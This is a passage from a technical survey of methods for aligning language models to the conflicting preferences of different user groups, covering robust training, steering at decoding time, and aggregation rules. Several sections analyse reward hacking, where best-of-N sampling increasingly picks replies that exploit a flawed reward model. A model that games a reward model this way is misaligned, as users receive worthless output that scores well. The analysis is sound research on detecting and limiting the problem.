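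Multi-objective decoding also has to keep all its models in memory. Three models with 7 billion parameters each take up about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Shi and colleagues reduce this by storing the models as low-rank adapters or spreading them over several machines. Even with adapters, the system still makes a separate prediction for each criterion at every token. Rewarded soups avoids both the extra memory and the extra predictions by averaging the models' parameters, though the best policy for a given weighting may not be among the averages.

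### Time per answer

Son and colleagues timed their robust decoding method, RMOD, against several alternatives. They used Gemma-2-2B on one A100 GPU, with 16 candidates and, for the blockwise methods, blocks of 16 tokens. The last column below shows how much text a steered model can write before its extra computing time equals that of a retraining run, assumed to take 1,000 GPU-hours.

| Method | Seconds per 100 tokens | Extra seconds | Tokens to break even |
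|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 3.28 | 2.96 | 122 million |
| Controlled decoding | 3.14 | 2.82 | 128 million |
| Best-of-16 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 529 million |
| Single response from a trained model | 0.32 | 0 | – |

The robust rule itself slows decoding by less than 5%. Nearly all of RMOD's extra decoding time comes from choosing among 16 candidates for every block. Best-of-16 generates just as many candidate tokens but takes less than a third of the time, probably because it scores only complete responses. However, its users see nothing until all 16 responses are finished. At these speeds, a 240-token reply appears all at once after 2.4 seconds with best-of-16. RMOD takes 7.9 seconds in total but can show its first block after about half a second.

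RMOD breaks even at about 122 million tokens, which is 3.6 million GPU-seconds divided by 2.96 GPU-seconds per 100 tokens. At 300 tokens per reply, that is about 405,000 replies, or six weeks for a service that writes 10,000 replies a day. An operator who changes the weights every month would therefore use less compute by steering than by retraining. If the alternative were 66 retraining runs, the break-even point would be 8 billion tokens.

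Small training runs make up for their compute much sooner. Ramesh and colleagues needed three to five hours per random seed on an A100 machine to train Gemma-2B on survey answers from five countries. If that machine had one GPU, five hours would equal the extra GPU time RMOD uses on about 600,000 tokens. Steering also takes compute to set up, and Son and colleagues' value functions took about eight GPU-hours for each pass through the training data. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different datasets, but steering did not clearly take less compute to set up.

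Distillation can remove most of RMOD's inference time, because the distilled version answers as quickly as any other single model. At the measured speed, generating the 16,000 responses used to train it would take at most 37 GPU-hours. The distilled model would save that many GPU-hours after generating about 4.5 million tokens, not counting the compute used for fine-tuning.

These timings are for a 2-billion-parameter model on one GPU, and the ratios could be quite different for a large service. The value function was about a third the size of the language model, so it should account for a smaller share of the computation with a larger model. Best-of-16 took only three times as long as a single response because a lightly used GPU can generate many candidates in parallel. A busy server has less spare capacity, so best-of-16 could take closer to 16 times as long there.

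### How fast robust training converges

Ramesh and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best possible loss for the worst-off group. Define the error as the worst group's loss under the trained policy minus the lowest worst-group loss that any policy in the class can achieve. After $T$ steps with $K$ groups, the expected error is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\,\Big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2 \ln K\Big)}$$

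The three constants are upper limits on the size of the parameters ($B_\Theta$), the gradient ($B_\nabla$) and the loss ($B_\ell$). The error falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. $N/\min_g N_g$ is one divided by the smallest group's share of the data, so reaching the same error also takes more steps when that share is smaller.

Suppose there are two groups, $\beta$ is 1, and neither the parameter vector nor the difference between two responses' features is longer than 1. The bound then guarantees an error below 0.1 after about 100,000 steps with a 20% minority, and after about 2 million with a 1% minority. An error of 0.1 is fairly large here, since a policy that rates two responses as equally likely to be preferred has a loss of only 0.69. Training may converge much faster than the bound implies.

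Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a version that samples each group equally often instead of in proportion to its data. Its convergence bound depends on the number of groups instead of one over the smallest group's share of the data. This bound is never worse, and with two groups, one of which has 1% of the data, it cuts the required steps by a factor of 50. They chose the proportional version because it was the most numerically stable. Sampling a small group more often repeats the same few comparisons, so it speeds up optimisation without adding information.

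The proof requires a convex loss. Ramesh and colleagues show that the DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies, where training changes only the model's last layer. The result doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many layers. It applies to the parameters averaged over all training steps, but the published algorithm returns the final ones.

More importantly, the bound applies only to loss on the recorded comparisons. A model can meet it by memorising a small group's data and still perform poorly for new users from that group. Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers.

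The guarantee covers an unlisted group only if its comparisons look like a mixture of the listed groups' comparisons. Its loss is then an average of theirs, so it can't exceed the largest. If a developer lists only secular and Christian users, a Buddhist user's preferences may not match any mixture of theirs, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover dissenters within a listed group, because the group's loss is an average over its members.

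### Learning what a small group wants

When methods train on rewards, a max-min rule can also only be as good as its estimate of each group's reward. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, so a small group's model has little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this by assuming that the groups share some underlying tastes. It uses everyone's comparisons to train a common set of features, then gives each group its own weights on those features. The error bound on a group's reward shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of that group.

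They tested this on three tasks with simulated groups: film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. For the film reviews, GPT-2 wrote for a majority that liked short reviews and a minority that liked short, positive ones. For the maths problems, which a maths version of Qwen solved, both groups gave some credit for a correct answer, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score on the first two tasks.

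| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths, so both methods leave a sizeable gap. Sharing features helped the smallest groups most. On the maths task, sharing did worse once the minority reached 15%, probably because the group then had enough data for its own reward model and the shared features restricted it. MaxMin-RLHF also scored lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

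Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how many comparisons are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best max-min policy. As in ordinary preference training, one requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The max-min rule also requires enough data to identify the worst-off group. This second requirement grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how far the worst-off group is from the next candidate, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies it by about 16.

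The gap $\Delta$ is a difference in entropy, which measures how evenly a group's ideal policy spreads probability over responses. Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy isn't true in general. Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. Group 1 values the replies at 1 and 0, and group 2 values them at 1.5 and 1.4. Group 1 gets less reward under every policy, but group 2's ideal policy has the higher entropy because it splits probability 52 to 48 between the replies, while group 1's splits it 73 to 27. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition, such as one that fixes the arbitrary constant in each group's rewards.

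Even with such a condition, the figures would be far too large to guide data collection. The requirement also depends on the number of possible replies. With a gap of 1 and 100-token replies drawn from a 50,000-token vocabulary, one factor in the formula exceeds $10^{17}$.

A developer may not need to identify the worst-off group. If every group's estimated reward is within 0.01 of the truth, the lowest estimate is within 0.01 of the true lowest, whichever group it belongs to. When two groups are almost equally badly off, confusing them does little harm. The accuracy of the smallest group's reward model matters more, and the developer can check it directly on comparisons held back from training.

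### When more samples make answers worse

Steering depends on reward models too, and it becomes more prone to over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, as it gets more computing power. Suppose the religious group's reward model is accurate except for one rare kind of reply. For the grieving user, the reference policy gives a secular reply worth 0.5 in 79.9% of cases and a spiritual reply worth 0.9 in 20%. In the remaining 0.1%, it writes a string of religious phrases with no real comfort in it. This is worth nothing, but the reward model gives it a 1. Best-of-N then produces these averages:

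| Replies sampled | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| True value | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The reward model's score keeps rising while the true value peaks and then collapses. Ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw, since it affects one reply in a thousand.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen in general. Their bound on regret, the gap between the chosen reply's true value and that of some better policy, has two main terms. One shrinks roughly as $C/N$, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply. The other grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a reply that the reward model overrates. Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference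 policy's responses. $C$ measures coverage, or how well the reference policy covers the better policy's responses:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the better policy always gives a reply that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. Best-of-16 has only about a 15% chance of sampling that reply. A 95% chance requires 299 samples, which would take nearly 19 seconds per 100 tokens if running time grew in proportion to the number of samples.

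More computing power can't fully overcome poor coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for any alignment algorithm, there are cases where the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $C$ at 100 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, this bound is 0.05, and it rises to 0.16 if the good reply is ten times rarer. The limit comes from the reward model's errors, so training against the same reward model doesn't avoid it. Fresh feedback on the rare replies would help, because it improves the reward model where it is weakest.

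Errors in the reward models matter for any rule that favours small groups. When a system combines reward models in a weighted sum, the error of the sum is at most the weighted average of their errors. Suppose the error is 0.02 for the secular group's model and 0.10 for the religious group's, which has less data. With equal weights, the combined error is at most 0.06. If a max-min rule puts all the weight on the religious group, the error is 0.10. The rule moves weight towards the group whose reward model is easiest to exploit, and good replies for that group are often also the rarest.

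Son and colleagues' best-of-N results are weak evidence of this. When they selected for the worst criterion, the win rate was lower with sixteen samples (52.6%) than with eight (54.2%). The difference is within the noise for 1,024 prompts, but selecting for harmlessness alone gave a similar pattern.

### A more cautious way to sample

An operator can limit over-optimisation by keeping $N$ small, but this also makes good rare replies harder to find. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm they call inference-time pessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The ideal policy is then

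$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. The system approximates this policy in three steps:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy, score them, and use the scores to estimate $\lambda$.
2. Go through a set of $N$ responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $\lambda$.
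3. Return the first response accepted. If the system accepts none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

For the grieving user, setting $\beta$ to 0.05 puts the cut-off at 0.65, so the ideal policy never gives the secular reply. It gives the spiritual reply 99.3% of the time and the string of religious phrases 0.7% of the time, for an average true value of 0.89. A larger $N$ only brings the output closer to these figures. Above the cut-off, a response's probability rises linearly with its score, and here no response can become more than about seven times as likely as it was before steering.

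The KL-penalised policy raises probabilities exponentially. At $\beta = 0.01$, it produces the string of phrases 99% of the time, compared with 1.5% under the chi-squared penalty. Values of $\beta$ aren't exactly comparable between the two penalties, but the example shows how easily a KL penalty can become too weak.

Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The guarantee requires setting $\beta$ based on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, and an operator rarely knows either. Best-of-N can't achieve the same guarantee in general, even with the ideal $N$, but it comes close when the better policy doesn't raise any response's probability by a large factor.

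Caution also underserves minorities. Suppose the reference policy gives the spiritual reply only 1% of the time, and the secular reply correspondingly more often. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the cautious policy gives the spiritual reply 9% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.005 raises this to 80%, but the string of phrases then appears 10% of the time. The penalty can't distinguish a rare reply that is good but wanted by few users from a rare reply that exploits the reward model. Only a better reward model or a reference policy that gives the good reply more often would resolve this.

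Huang and colleagues compared the cautious algorithm with best-of-N on mathematics and chemistry questions, using 8,192 samples and Phi-3-Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, as the base model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6% compared with the base model, while the cautious algorithm raised it by 0.9%. The cautious algorithm did better in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were small enough to be noise. The team chose the best $\beta$ for each combination but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N, which favours their method. The questions have right answers, so the experiment doesn't test conflicts between groups.

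Coverage also matters in later work. *Best-of-Tails*, from March 2026, treats it as a precondition for steering by sampling and describes inference-aware fine-tuning as one way to improve it. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces reward scores with a model of which response people would prefer in a direct comparison. This can represent preferences that no single score can. If three equally sized groups rank three replies as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The paper's method samples $N$ responses and finds the mix of them that does best against its strongest alternative. In this example, that mix gives each reply a third of the time. The method's error bound, like earlier ones, grows with the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of coverage.

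### Assumptions, guarantees and failure modes

| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group robust preference optimisation | Listed groups; convex loss | Worst group's training loss approaches the lowest possible | Overfits a small group, or leaves a group off the list |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Known groups; linear rewards built from shared features | Near-best max-min reward with enough data, subject to the entropy condition | Groups share too little, or scores aren't comparable |
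| Multi-objective decoding | Near-optimal models with a common reference policy and $\beta$ | Bounded loss for the exact mixture of complete responses | Models have drifted far, or token-by-token choices miss the best reply |
| Rewarded soups | Fine-tuning from a common start | None in general | Averaged parameters behave unlike either model |
| RMOD | Accurate value functions; comparable scores | The exact game equalises the expected values of all criteria with positive weight | Value functions overrate a block, or no candidate is good |
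| Best-of-N | Accurate reward model; well-chosen $N$ | Near-best regret if coverage is good for every response | Too many samples find the reward model's mistakes |
| Inference-time pessimism | Well-chosen $\beta$; enough samples | Best possible regret up to a constant, with no decline as $N$ grows | Suppresses good replies that the reference policy rarely gives |

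## Can training prepare a model for later steering?

Best-of-N can return a spiritual reply only if the model writes one among its N samples, and training determines how often that happens. A developer who expects the model to be steered later can therefore train it with that in mind. Distilling RMOD did the reverse, using training to copy the results of steering into the model's parameters. Preparing a model for steering leaves some choices open until deployment, but every method still fixes others during training.

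### Training for a known procedure

Developers usually judge a trained model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which its response beats the reference policy's. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that if users will see only the best of several responses, the win rate should compare the best responses from each model, for example the best of four. They prove that the policy that maximises this win rate minus a KL penalty also solves the ordinary KL-penalised problem for some transformed reward. Developers can therefore keep the usual training algorithm and change only the reward scores.

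Finding the exact transformation is infeasible for a real language model, so their practical method approximates it in three steps:

1. For each training prompt, sample 100 responses from the reference policy. Replace a new response's score with the share of those 100 that it beats, counting a tie as half.
2. Pass that share, $u$, through a function suited to the procedure, such as $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4.
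3. Train with PPO on the result.

The exponential function emphasises the very best responses. Moving a response from the median to the 90th percentile adds about 8,000 to its transformed score, and moving it from the 90th to the 99th adds about 11,800. Without the transformation, the first improvement would count more than four times as much as the second. The emphasis makes sense because best-of-4 rarely returns a median response, which beats the other three only one time in eight.

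The team tested this on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model. The method's best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the best alternative's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on Reddit summaries. The team determined wins with a larger reward model, which matched human choices on about 77% of comparisons. The same approach works against attackers who repeat a harmful request until the model gives a bad answer. In that case the worst of N responses matters, and a transformation that emphasises the lowest scores raised the win rate by up to 5%.

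The developer doesn't need to know N exactly. Balashankar and colleagues tuned one transformation for best-of-2 and another for best-of-4, and both beat the other methods at 2, 4 and 32 samples. The single reward is a bigger limitation, because the method doesn't prepare a model for users who would choose different responses from the same four samples.

### Preparing for several users at once

Inference-aware meta-alignment, the method of Takakura and colleagues, handles several rewards. Let $\mathcal{T}_i[\pi]$ be the policy that results when a system samples N responses from $\pi$ and returns the one with the highest $r_i$. The training objective is

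$$\max_\pi\; g\big(R_1[\pi], \dots, R_m[\pi]\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad R_i[\pi] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{T}_i[\pi]}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

The function $g$ combines the $m$ scores and can be a weighted sum, the minimum, or a smooth compromise between them. Using the minimum gives a max-min objective in which each group's score is based on the response it will get after selection.

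Ordinary expected reward is linear in the policy, so each response contributes its probability times its reward, whatever else the model might write. The new objective is non-linear. In the grieving user's case, a policy that gives the secular reply half the time and the spiritual reply half the time is worth 0.94 to both groups under best-of-4. But the two policies it mixes, one always secular and one always spiritual, average only 0.5 for each group.

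GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, assumes a linear objective. It samples several responses to a prompt, compares each one's reward with the average, and makes the better ones more likely. Takakura and colleagues keep this procedure but replace the reward with a functional derivative, the rate at which the objective would rise if the policy gave that response slightly more probability. For best-of-N it is

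$$\tilde r(y) = -\int_{r(y)}^{r_{\max}} N\, C(r)^{N-1}\, dr$$

where $C(r)$ is the share of the policy's responses that score at most $r$. The algorithm estimates $C$ from the responses it has already sampled, so the extra work is little more than sorting their scores. For a weighted sum, it adds up the derivatives for the different rewards using the same weights. For the minimum, it uses only the derivative for the lowest-scoring reward.

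Suppose N is 4 and the algorithm has sampled four responses, which two users rank in opposite orders:

| Response | Reward, user 1 | Reward, user 2 | Derivative, user 1 | Derivative, user 2 | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.23 |

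All four have an average reward of 0.5, so ordinary GRPO would treat them alike. The derivative favours A and D, each of which is one user's favourite, over the two compromises.

Takakura and colleagues prove that exact updates converge to the best policy exponentially fast, whether $g$ is a weighted sum or the minimum. Their guarantee for the practical algorithm includes an error term too large for the guarantee to be informative at the settings they used, so the support for that algorithm comes from experiments. With N = 4, eight samples per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the derivative's squared error is 18.

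The first is the test with target lengths of 50 and 150 tokens, in which ordinary training left Mistral 7B writing only medium-length replies. The prepared models' replies divided more sharply into short and long as N rose from 2 to 16. On the paper's reward scale, a 100-token reply lowers each user's reward by 0.038. If a model wrote 50 or 150 tokens equally often, the average reduction for each user would be 0.076 with a single sample, but only 0.010 with best-of-4.

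In the second experiment, the team trained Alpaca 7B for best-of-4 with several weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They held both the prepared and the ordinary models to a KL divergence of about 0.1, and scored responses to 1,000 test prompts with larger reward models than those used in training. With best-of-4, the prepared models' Pareto front was further out than the ordinary models'. The same was true with best-of-8 and with Mistral 7B, though the paper shows these results only in plots. Best-of-4 can add about 0.6 to the KL divergence, so selection may have changed the output much more than training did.

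Without best-of-4, the prepared models did not beat the ordinary ones, which were trained directly for the average reward of a single response. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) explains why in general terms. A best-of-N objective doesn't penalise N − 1 failures if one sample succeeds, so it can favour a model that is less coherent on average. An operator who later switches to one sample per answer, perhaps to save compute, would have trained the model with the wrong objective.

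A safety problem also arises when harmlessness is one of the criteria. The objective measures harmlessness only after selecting for harmlessness. Training therefore does little to penalize replies that are helpful but harmful, and a system that selects for helpfulness alone may return such replies. A developer could avoid this by including harmlessness in every reward used for selection.

Training still fixes the list of rewards, the rule for combining them and the expected number of samples. Both experiments used weighted sums, so they don't show how well the max-min version protects the worst-off group. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the fixed list by training on sets of responses under a distribution of possible reward functions. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains for variety across weightings of the rewards. According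 to that paper, an objective built from weighted sums may not cover the whole Pareto front, since some compromises aren't optimal under any weighting.

### Training a model to follow scores or rules

Best-of-N generates several responses for each answer. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, avoid this by writing the desired reward scores into the prompt. To prepare the model, they score every response in a dataset on each criterion, put the scores on a common scale, and add them to the prompts. They fine-tune the model to reproduce each response given its scores. Poor responses are useful too, because the model learns from them what a low score means.

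Few existing responses score highly on several criteria at once. The next stage therefore generates 20,000 new responses by prompting the model for high scores. It keeps those above the 70th percentile on at least one criterion and trains the model on them, together with similarly filtered examples from the original data.

At deployment, a formula turns the user's weights into target scores. With two criteria, a weight of 0.5 or more sets the target at the highest score seen in training, and a lower weight sets it proportionally lower in the range. For example, weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness set the targets at the top helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 60% of the way up the range. Equal weights set both targets at the top, and it is possible that no training response achieved both scores. If none did, the model has to extrapolate, and its output is not guaranteed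 to maximise the weighted sum.

Rewards-in-Context needs far less compute than retraining. For two criteria and five weightings, training a separate Llama-2 7B model for each weighting took 1,477 GPU-hours, and rewarded soups took 623. Rewards-in-Context took 54 without the generated responses and 153 with two rounds of them. Each retrained model took about 295 GPU-hours, so Rewards-in-Context would save compute even for an operator who wanted only one weighting.

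Rewards-in-Context also achieved better trade-offs than both alternatives, according to the same reward models that had supplied the training scores. On summaries, some of its lead may come from starting with the base model, because the other methods started with a fine-tuned model that had become less faithful to the original posts.

Users can change the weights freely, but training fixes the list of criteria and the range of scores the model has seen. Adding a criterion requires scoring the dataset again and repeating the fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could request harmful target scores, so the operator should set the targets or limit their range.

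In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) use written rules instead of scores. They train a model to follow a "safety config" in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the user's message. A config for a game studio allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks. With this config, when asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model wrote about a character who serves juice, coffee and tea.

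The training data cover eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can allow any combination of them, which gives 256 possibilities, and ten templates turn these into 2,560 written configs. The team paired each training prompt with four configs, some that allow the request and some that forbid it. They generated responses and scored them with a small penalty for an allowed risk, a larger one for failing to answer, and the largest for a forbidden risk. Fine-tuning and DPO on 122,000 of the resulting pairs taught the model to prefer responses with lower penalties.

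The table compares the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B with the original model, which received the rules and five examples in its prompt. "New" configs allow risk categories, such as weapons and drugs, that the team left out of training.

| Model | Configs | Helpful and follows the rules | Helpful but breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | Familiar | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Trained | Familiar | 52.0% | 5.2% |
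| Prompt with examples | New | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained | New | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The trained model gives roughly twice as many useful, compliant answers as the prompted model, but it breaks the rules more often. Training clearly improves the team's overall score, in which one helpful answer that breaks the rules cancels one that follows them. An operator who considered a violation more than about five times as bad as a good answer is good would prefer the prompted model for new configs.

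Specialists wrote 200 prompts for five realistic scenarios. Human evaluators judged that 77% of the trained model's responses were helpful and followed the rules, while 8% were helpful but broke them. Violations were most common when the rules allowed only part of a request.

This approach gives operators the widest choice of rules, because new rules need no new reward model. But training fixes how the model balances refusing against breaking a rule, and a written config has no numerical weight to adjust. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues recommend that only authorised customers submit configs and that the model's provider review each one before use.

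### Reusing trained models under a new aggregation rule

Multi-objective decoding can combine single-criterion models for any weighted sum, but its formula fails for other rules, including max-min. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, extend it to a family of rules that includes both:

$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

Here $\alpha_i$ are the weights, and a lower $p$ emphasizes low scores more. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weights, the result is 0.5 when $p$ is 1 and 0.4 when $p$ is 0.5. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, 0.1.

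The operator states a requirement, such as an aggregate score of at least 0.5. The combinations of scores that satisfy it form a target set. The algorithm measures the average scores under the current weights, finds the nearest point in the target set, and updates the weights using the direction towards that point. Each round involves only a weighted sum, so multi-objective decoding can reuse the trained models.

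For example, suppose the max-min rule requires both helpfulness and harmlessness to reach 0.5, and equal weights give scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Only harmlessness falls short, so the next round puts all the weight on it, giving 0.1 and 0.6. Helpfulness now falls short, so the algorithm averages a direction towards helpfulness with the earlier one towards harmlessness, which restores equal weights and the original scores. Harmlessness falls short again, and averaging all three directions gives it a weight of two thirds. If the scores are then 0.6 and 0.5, both meet the requirement and the search ends.

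Xiong and Singh used seven rounds and estimated the scores from 100 samples in each. Changing the rule therefore requires generating about 700 responses instead of retraining the model.

The method also covers groups that care about the same criteria to different degrees, giving each group its own weights, $p$ and requirement. The algorithm can aim for outcomes that satisfy every group, or minimise a combined measure of how far each group is from its target. The groups must agree on how well a response meets each criterion. If religious users value a mention of faith and secular users dislike it, a single non-negative weight on "mentions faith" cannot represent both.

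Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama-2 7B against a max-min method that retrains the model. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the method's two scores was 0.034, compared with −0.135 for retraining. On harmlessness and humour, retraining did slightly better, at 1.146 against 1.097. Reusing existing models was competitive, but the paper's claim that it performs better holds for only one of the two pairs.

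They also simulated two groups with different requirements, at five weightings for each pair of criteria. Their method came closer to satisfying both groups than a retrained max-min model in seven of the ten cases. However, the five cases on harmlessness and helpfulness contain no real conflict, because the second group only required both scores to be non-negative, and any outcome that satisfied the first group would also meet that requirement. On harmlessness and humour, where the requirements do differ, the method came closer in three of the five cases.

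An operator can change the weights, $p$ and the requirements after training, but can only use criteria that have a trained model. Like multi-objective decoding, the method must also run every model for each token. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes an alternative that prepares a small portfolio of policies, with at least one close to optimal for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. Decision-makers can then compare finished policies without first agreeing on a value for $p$.

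## Who should set the weights, and by what rule?

Whether a developer trains a model for one weighting or prepares it for many, the developer still has to decide how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain. Researchers mostly defend three rules, which can lead to three different policies for the grieving user.

Suppose 80% of users are secular and 20% are religious. The secular reply is worth 1 to secular users and 0 to religious users, and the spiritual reply is worth 0 to secular users and 1 to religious users. A compromise reply that mentions both friends and faith is worth 0.6 to everyone. The model cannot tell users apart, and there is no KL penalty.

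| Rule | Policy | Secular users get | Religious users get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | Always the secular reply | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Max-min | Always the compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Proportional influence | Secular reply 80% of the time, spiritual 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Maximising the average assumes that a point of reward means the same to both groups and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Max-min also compares rewards across groups, but it ignores their sizes, and under it no gain to secular users justifies leaving religious users with 0 when they could have 0.6. The proportional rule doesn't compare rewards across groups, and gives each group's favourite reply a share of the answers equal to the group's share of the population.

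A rule that considers only first choices can leave some users worse off than necessary. If the model tossed a coin between the secular reply and the compromise, secular users would still average 0.8 and religious users would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. The Nash rule picks exactly that mixture. It raises each group's reward to the power of the group's share and maximises the product of the results. In the family of rules that Xiong and Singh use, it sits at $p = 0$, between the average and max-min. But someone still has to choose $p$, and *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that the best policy can be highly sensitive to that choice.

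### The case for the average

Averaging rewards can reject a reply that most users prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a population in which nine tenths of users slightly prefer one reply, which they value at 1, to an alternative they value at 0.5. The other tenth find the first reply offensive and value it at −10. The first reply wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it, but its average reward is −0.1, so the average rule rejects it. Max-min also rejects it, while a proportional rule would give it nine times in ten.

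Leaving the rule implicit is also a problem because what a model learns from pooled training depends on which alternatives annotators happen to compare. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that for 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the ranking even if nobody's preferences changed.

Their main argument for the average is that each group's Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant, so a sensible rule should rank replies the same way whatever constants the developer uses. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums do this. Max-min doesn't, because shifting one group's scores can change which group looks worst off. Among weighted sums, they favour counting everyone equally because any other weighting needs a special justification.

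This theorem covers only rules that score a reply using just the groups' rewards for that reply, so it doesn't rule out every way of protecting the worst-off. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count falls outside the theorem because it also uses rewards for other replies, and min-max regret falls outside for the same reason. The average still depends on the scale of each group's scores.

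*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up utilities in a more traditional way, with a theorem that derives it from widely accepted axioms. The paper notes in a footnote that the theorem concerns utilities over lotteries, whereas the paper's utilities are over definite outcomes.

Learning the average is hard even for a developer who has settled on it. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal it, so Shirali and colleagues considered a much richer dataset, in which someone from every group labels every pair of replies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses $y_2$ rather than everyone choosing $y_1$ are

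$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y_2)}{P(\text{all choose } y_1)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \big[r_u(y_2) - r_u(y_1)\big]\Big)$$

We can therefore infer the difference in average reward from unanimous choices, and training on only those choices with a modified DPO loss gives the right policy. But with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and gives the right policy has to discard every comparison on which the groups disagree. Suppose two groups choose one reply 90% of the time and two others choose the alternative 90% of the time. All four agree only 1.6% of the time, so the method would discard 98% of the labels on questions that divide the groups this way.

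The developer can keep that data by training a reward model for each group, averaging their scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This requires extra training and storage. In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups who preferred different lengths, the unanimous-only loss raised agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the team resampled the simulated choices until all three groups agreed on each pair, so the comparison doesn't account for the data lost by discarding labels.

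Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### How much should a small group decide?

Egalitarian arguments often start from why a group is badly served. Ramesh and colleagues want no group to lose out because of biases or imbalances in the training data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly argues that the way developers construct the training objective should not systematically disadvantage any group. This reasoning is persuasive when a group scores badly because the developer collected too little data from it, but less so when the group wants something that most people dislike, since serving it then takes away something others value.

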